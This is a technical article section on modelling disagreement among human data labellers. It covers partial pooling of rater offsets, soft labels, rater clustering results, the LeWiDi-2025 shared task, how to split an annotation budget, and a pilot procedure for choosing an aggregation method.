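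These results come from only two datasets, and the quality checks that identified the spammers may have made mistakes. Fleisig and colleagues suggest using evidence that doesn't depend on agreement about contested items, such as how long people spent on the task or how they answered test questions with known answers. A careful minority rater should pass these questions as easily as anyone else, provided that none of them divides the groups. High agreement on a question doesn't guarantee that, because if 20% of raters are in the minority, a question that divides the groups still gets 80% agreement.

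## When does modelling raters work better than averaging them?

Test questions can show that a minority rater is careful, but what to do with that rater's labels depends on what the labels are for. Suppose 100 people judge a headline and 60 of them call it misleading.

If the goal is to find out whether the headline is misleading, the votes are evidence about a fact, and knowing more about the raters helps only if some are more accurate than others or if many share a bias. If the goal is to measure how opinion divides in a population, the 60% is itself the quantity to estimate. Choosing a representative sample then matters more than modelling the raters, since a hundred students can't show how a whole country would vote. Correcting for strictness would be a mistake here, because strict people belong to the population too.

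When the goal is to predict one particular person's answer, guessing "misleading" for everybody is right 60% of the time. Doing better requires information about the person.

Labels for training an AI system can serve any of these purposes, depending on what the system should output. A middle way between taking a majority vote and modelling the raters is to train on each item's vote shares, known as soft labels. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) reports that this raised accuracy on ambiguous images by 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points compared with training on the majority label. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a large 2025 study in which training on vote shares, or on every label separately, beat more complex methods. Neither approach requires knowing who gave which label.

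Pooling is riskier when the labels are used to score an AI system. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examines language models that judge other systems' output. When human raters disagree, comparing a judge with their pooled label often makes the judge appear to match or surpass them. As in the comparison of lay panels with fact-checkers, a pooled label is less noisy than a single rater's, so a judge no better than an ordinary rater can agree with the pooled label more closely than two humans agree with each other. A fair test compares the judge with a human whose own label is not in the pool. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) adds that common ways of validating such judges can work poorly when an item has more than one correct rating.

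### How much weight a rater's own labels deserve

An analyst can predict a rater's next label from that rater's earlier labels, from the average of all raters, or from a combination of the two, which is called partial pooling. The analyst first subtracts each item's average from its labels. Let the variance of what remains be 1, and let *t* be the share that comes from raters' stable offsets, such as strictness. The other 1 − *t* comes from occasion noise and from raters' leanings on single items.

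The average of a rater's *n* labels then has a variance of $t + (1-t)/n$, of which only *t* reflects the offset. The best estimate of the offset multiplies the rater's average by

$$w = \frac{t}{t+(1-t)/n} = \frac{nt}{nt+1-t}$$

With *t* = 0.2, this weight is 0.5 after 4 labels and 0.8 after 16. If a rater has scored items 10 points above the other raters on average, the estimated offset is 5 points after 4 labels and 8 points after 16. The table shows the expected squared error of three ways to estimate the offset.

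| Labels from the rater | Weight | Assume no offset | Use only the rater's average | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | Impossible | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 64 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With fewer than four labels per rater, ignoring the differences between raters works better than taking each rater's record at face value. The break-even point is (1 − *t*)/*t* labels per rater, so it would be 19 if *t* were 0.05. On average, partial pooling does at least as well as either alternative if the analyst has a good estimate of *t*.

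The possible gain is also limited, because a rater's offset accounts for only 20% of the variance in their next label. After 16 labels, partial pooling reduces the squared error in predicting that label from 1 to 0.84. Even a perfect estimate of the offset would reduce it no further than 0.8.

A retest can easily overestimate *t*, because the stable share of disagreement also includes raters' leanings on single items. Those leanings help predict answers to other items only if raters form types or differ along a common scale.

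For a new rater, *n* is zero, so the formula gives all the weight to the overall average. This is why offsets had no reliable advantage for unseen raters in the study by Gantt and colleagues. A project can avoid the problem by starting every new rater on the same 16 or so items.

The same formula gives the reliability of an item's average rating, where *n* is now the number of raters and *t* is the correlation between two raters' scores. *PainterBench* (2026), a drawing benchmark for language models, uses it to decide how many people should rate each picture. In an earlier collection of drawings, two raters' creativity scores correlated at 0.39, so the average of eight ratings has a reliability of 0.84. Five ratings would be enough to reach 0.75.

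A project with a fixed number of labels has to choose between having more raters and getting more labels from each one. With 4,000 labels, it could hire 1,000 people for 4 labels each or 250 people for 16 each. The larger panel represents a population better, but the smaller one provides more information about each rater.

### Clusters of raters against a majority vote

Models have learned from many raters at once since at least 2013, when Cohn and Specia treated raters as related prediction tasks. Xu and Jurgens surveyed more than 110 works and conclude that the most successful models use partial pooling, but they warn that such models can overfit to noise in a particular dataset.

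In the broadest recent comparison, from May 2026, Belay and colleagues used 40 datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages. They could test clustering on only 15 of them, because the other 25 had no more raters than labels per item, so each rater became a cluster. For these 15 datasets, they trained language models on majority votes, on individual raters' labels or on the labels of three to five clusters. Some versions used a separate model for each rater or cluster, while others used a shared model with one output for each. The final answer was decided by a vote among the outputs.

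They scored every method by macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each label and weights all labels equally. The table shows averages of their published scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Trained on | All 15 datasets | 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Majority votes | 52.7 | 57.7 |
| Individual raters, separate models | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| Individual raters, shared model | 57.2 | 60.7 |
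| Clusters, separate models | 61.4 | 62.0 |
| Clusters, shared model | 64.1 | 63.6 |

The last column leaves out three datasets on which the majority-vote model seems to have learned nothing. On Nigerian Pidgin sentiment it scored 23.5, and a model that called every text negative would score about 24. Its scores on Mozambican Portuguese sentiment and English hate speech also match those of a model that gives every text the same label. Without these three datasets, the advantage of clusters with a shared model over majority votes falls from 11 points to 6. Even 6 may be too high, because the paper gives two different majority-vote scores for Yorùbá sentiment, 51.9 and 21.9, and giving every text the same label would produce the lower one.

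Separate models for individual raters did worse than the majority vote on 8 of the 15 datasets. The formula for partial pooling helps explain why. In the Pidgin data, one rater supplied 7,982 labels and another only 676, and a separate model for the second rater has to learn the whole task from those 676. A shared model learns the language from everyone's labels and uses each rater's own labels only to learn how that rater differs. Grouping raters into clusters also helps because each output is trained on more labels.

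These results don't show that the clusters are real types, because Belay and colleagues did not compare them with random groups of the same sizes, which would also have combined sparse labels. They also scored all methods against the majority vote, so correctly predicting a minority's answers did not raise a model's score.

### Predicting individual raters

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared task, in which research teams compete on the same data, that tested predictions of individual labels. Fifteen teams worked with four datasets. They could predict how the labels for each item would divide, what each rater would answer, or both. The table shows the errors for individual answers. For sarcasm and paraphrases, the error is the distance between the predicted score and the rater's score, as a share of the scale. For irony and inference,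 it is an error rate.

| | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrases | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 872 | 506 | 4 | 4 |
| Labels per rater, average | 37 | 186 | 500 | 483 |
| Always the most frequent label | 0.239 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.345 |
| Overall winner | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| Best system on the dataset | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.080 | 0.124 |

On irony, the winner was the only system significantly better than the baseline, and it still made 91% as many errors as the baseline did. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the task was difficult because there were so many raters. But the sarcasm dataset had more raters, with fewer labels from each, and the winner reduced the error there by 35%. Perhaps people's judgements of irony are less consistent from one item to the next.

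The large gains on paraphrases and inference may not carry over to other projects. All four raters had explained their labels, and the best systems used these explanations. An explanation such as "the text doesn't say so" can almost reveal the label.

The baseline also ignores the text, so beating it doesn't prove that a system has learned anything about raters. The winning team's own tests are better evidence. The team gave a language model as many of a rater's earlier labels as would fit in the prompt, and this produced large gains across the datasets. Demographic information made a negligible difference.

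Modelling individuals also helped some teams predict the spread of answers. The three best systems overall predicted each rater's label and then combined the predictions. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the one that came second. But on irony, a system that used the text without any information about raters tied for first place in predicting the spread.

All the raters in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the shared task can't show whether any of these systems would work for new raters.

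### More items or more raters per item?

A project that wants to compare two AI systems has to divide its budget between items and raters. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated this choice in *Forest vs Tree*. They fitted a statistical model to real labels and used it to generate answers for human raters and two systems. System A answered just as humans do, while system B's answers were partly random. They then looked for the smallest number of labels that reliably showed A to be better.

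They scored the systems in several ways. Accuracy measures how often a system's most frequent answer matches the raters' most frequent answer. Total variation measures how much a system's distribution of answers differs from the raters' distribution.

| | Accuracy: labels needed | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: labels needed | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
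| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive texts, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

When systems were compared on accuracy, labelling more items worked better than collecting more answers per item, because a majority vote hides system B's noise. With more answers per item, B's most frequent answer matches A's more often. In one set of simulations with 2,500 labels, A scored strictly higher than B in 86% of runs with one answer per item, but in only 41% with 100 answers on each of 25 items. The result depends partly on the design, since the simulated systems answered each item as many times as the raters did, whereas many real systems give a single answer.

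Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, summarise the results as a choice between rating more items, to improve majority-vote accuracy, and using more raters per item, to capture the range of opinion. They also say that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few. Going by the figures above, that applies to measuring the range of opinion, since one or two raters were best for accuracy. Earlier findings also differ. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating many documents once gave more stable results than rating half as many twice, while *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting up to 100 responses per item can make results more reproducible.

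The small budgets for total variation need some caution, because a thousand labels with 120 raters per item cover only eight comments. That may be enough to detect a system that is noisier on every comment, but it can't represent all the ways a real system might fail.

The simulation also treated the labels on different items as independent, although most people rate many items. If *K* raters each judge all *N* items, the variance of the overall average is

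$$\frac{\sigma_m^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{NK}$$

where $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance between items, $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance of raters' offsets and $\sigma_e^2$ is everything else. Adding items does nothing to the middle term, so a small panel's strictness remains in the result however many items it judges.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) therefore repeated the analysis by resampling real labels and tracking who gave them. In the toxicity data, the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch. Keeping these batches together raised the number of labels needed from 500 to 2,500 for accuracy, and from 500 to 1,000 for a measure of the spread.

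Using more items with fewer raters each was not always better either. For accuracy on the chatbot conversations, the new study needed 5,000 labels with 40 raters per item, whether or not it tracked raters across items. The earlier simulation needed 1,000 labels with one rater per item. The best split between items and raters evidently depends on the data and the simulation as well as the measure, so a project should test it on its own pilot labels.

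### When a simple vote is hard to beat

Weighting raters by accuracy can't help much if they are all good. If eleven raters are each right 90% of the time and make errors independently, a majority vote is wrong on about three items in 10,000. In *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026) used eleven language models as raters and combined their labels by simple vote. They cite earlier studies in which a simple vote beat the Dawid–Skene model and GLAD with 10 to 20 fairly accurate raters, because the more complex models fitted noise. Their vote reached a macro-F1 of 0.987 when sorting encyclopedia summaries into 14 classes. It still made far more errors than it would have if the models' errors were independent, so the models probably shared many errors, which weights based on agreement wouldn't correct either.

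A plain average can even be the better estimate of a group's own opinion. Suppose a group makes up a share *s* of an item's *n* raters, its average differs from that of the other raters by *d*, and answers within each group have variance $\sigma^2$. The group's own votes are unbiased but few. The overall average is biased but contains less noise. The group's votes give the smaller squared error only if

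$$n > \frac{\sigma^2}{s(1-s)\,d^2}$$

If 60% of one group and 40% of an equally large one say "true", a group's own average estimates its view more accurately than the pooled average only when each item has more than 24 raters. For a group that makes up a fifth of the panel, each item needs more than 37. If two equal groups differ by 80% to 20%, two raters are enough, one from each group. Most projects have far fewer raters than modest differences require, so splitting the votes by group helps them mainly on sharply divisive items.

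Partial pooling again offers a compromise by pulling each group's estimate towards the overall average.

### Choosing a method

The following procedure uses a pilot to find out how complex a model the project needs. It assumes the project team has already decided what the labels are for.

1. **Repeat some labels.** About 20 raters label the same 100 items twice, at least two weeks apart. The items should be a random sample of the project's material, not ones chosen for earlier disagreement.
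2. **Test for stable disagreement.** The analyst subtracts between-rater agreement from within-rater agreement. If the gap is less than about two standard errors, the pilot gives no good reason to model the raters.
3. **Separate response style.** The analyst estimates partially pooled offsets on half of the items and checks whether they improve predictions on the other half.
4. **Test groups on held-out items.** The analyst forms groups from the first session's labels on half of the items, then predicts the second session's labels on the other half. Real groups should predict better than offsets alone, random groups of the same sizes and a model with a continuous trait.
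5. **Choose the simplest method that fits the result and the purpose.** The table below gives the options.

| Pilot result | To find one fact | To estimate the spread of opinion | To predict a known rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stable disagreement | Plain average or majority vote | Vote shares | The same prediction for everyone |
| Useful offsets, no groups | Average after correcting for offsets | Uncorrected vote shares from a representative panel | Rater offsets |
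| Groups that predict held-out labels | Average over a balanced panel | Group-specific labels, weighted by each group's share of the population | The group's label, adjusted for the rater's offset |

Useful labels can look unreliable when the analysis ignores response style. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), crowd workers rated dialogues between users and recommendation chatbots. When the analysis ignored differences between raters, the reliability of a single rating was zero on most questions. An analysis that included rater effects showed that the workers agreed about which dialogues were better.

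Estimating groups also takes more raters per item than estimating offsets. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that about 20 raters per item were enough to attribute polarisation to groups fairly reliably, and further raters added little. With fewer raters, a group-specific label may mostly reflect which raters happened to see the item.

A balanced panel is the right choice for factual questions if the groups lean in opposite directions to a similar extent. If one group is better informed, balancing gives the less informed group too much influence, and it would be better to weight raters by their accuracy on questions with known answers.

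In an invented example, a platform wants one accuracy score for each of 1,000 political headlines. In its pilot, 20 liberals and 20 conservatives label headlines as true or false. Raters who label a headline twice give the same answer 80% of the time, and different raters agree 65% of the time, so 15 of the 35 percentage points of disagreement between raters, or 43%, are stable. Offsets improve predictions slightly. Grouping raters by party improves them further on headlines that weren't used to estimate the groups' tendencies, while grouping raters at random doesn't help.

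The groups have passed the test, but the platform wants to establish a fact, so it should average the labels of a balanced panel. If two raters' labels correlate at 0.2, the average needs 12 raters, six from each party, to reach a reliability of 0.75. That is too few to show which headlines divide the parties, because the difference between the two parties' averages has a standard error of up to 29 percentage points. Where such a division matters, the platform would need more raters to detect it and a fact-checker to decide which side is right.

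Suppose a project wants to train a model for an interpretation task, predicting how readers will divide over whether one sentence follows from another. Earlier experiments found some stable disagreement about contested entailment items, and offsets improved predictions for known raters while individual slopes did not. These results suggest what the project's pilot would find. No groups of raters have yet passed the fourth step for inference in general.

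The project should therefore train on vote shares from a representative panel. It should not correct for strictness, since the readers whose answers it is meant to predict will also include strict and lenient people. To also find its regular raters' slips, it can compare their labels with predictions based on their offsets. After 60 labels, a rater's own average would have a weight of 0.94 if *t* is 0.2, and 0.87 if *t* is 0.1. Group-specific labels would make sense only for a narrow set of items such as "Some oaks are trees".
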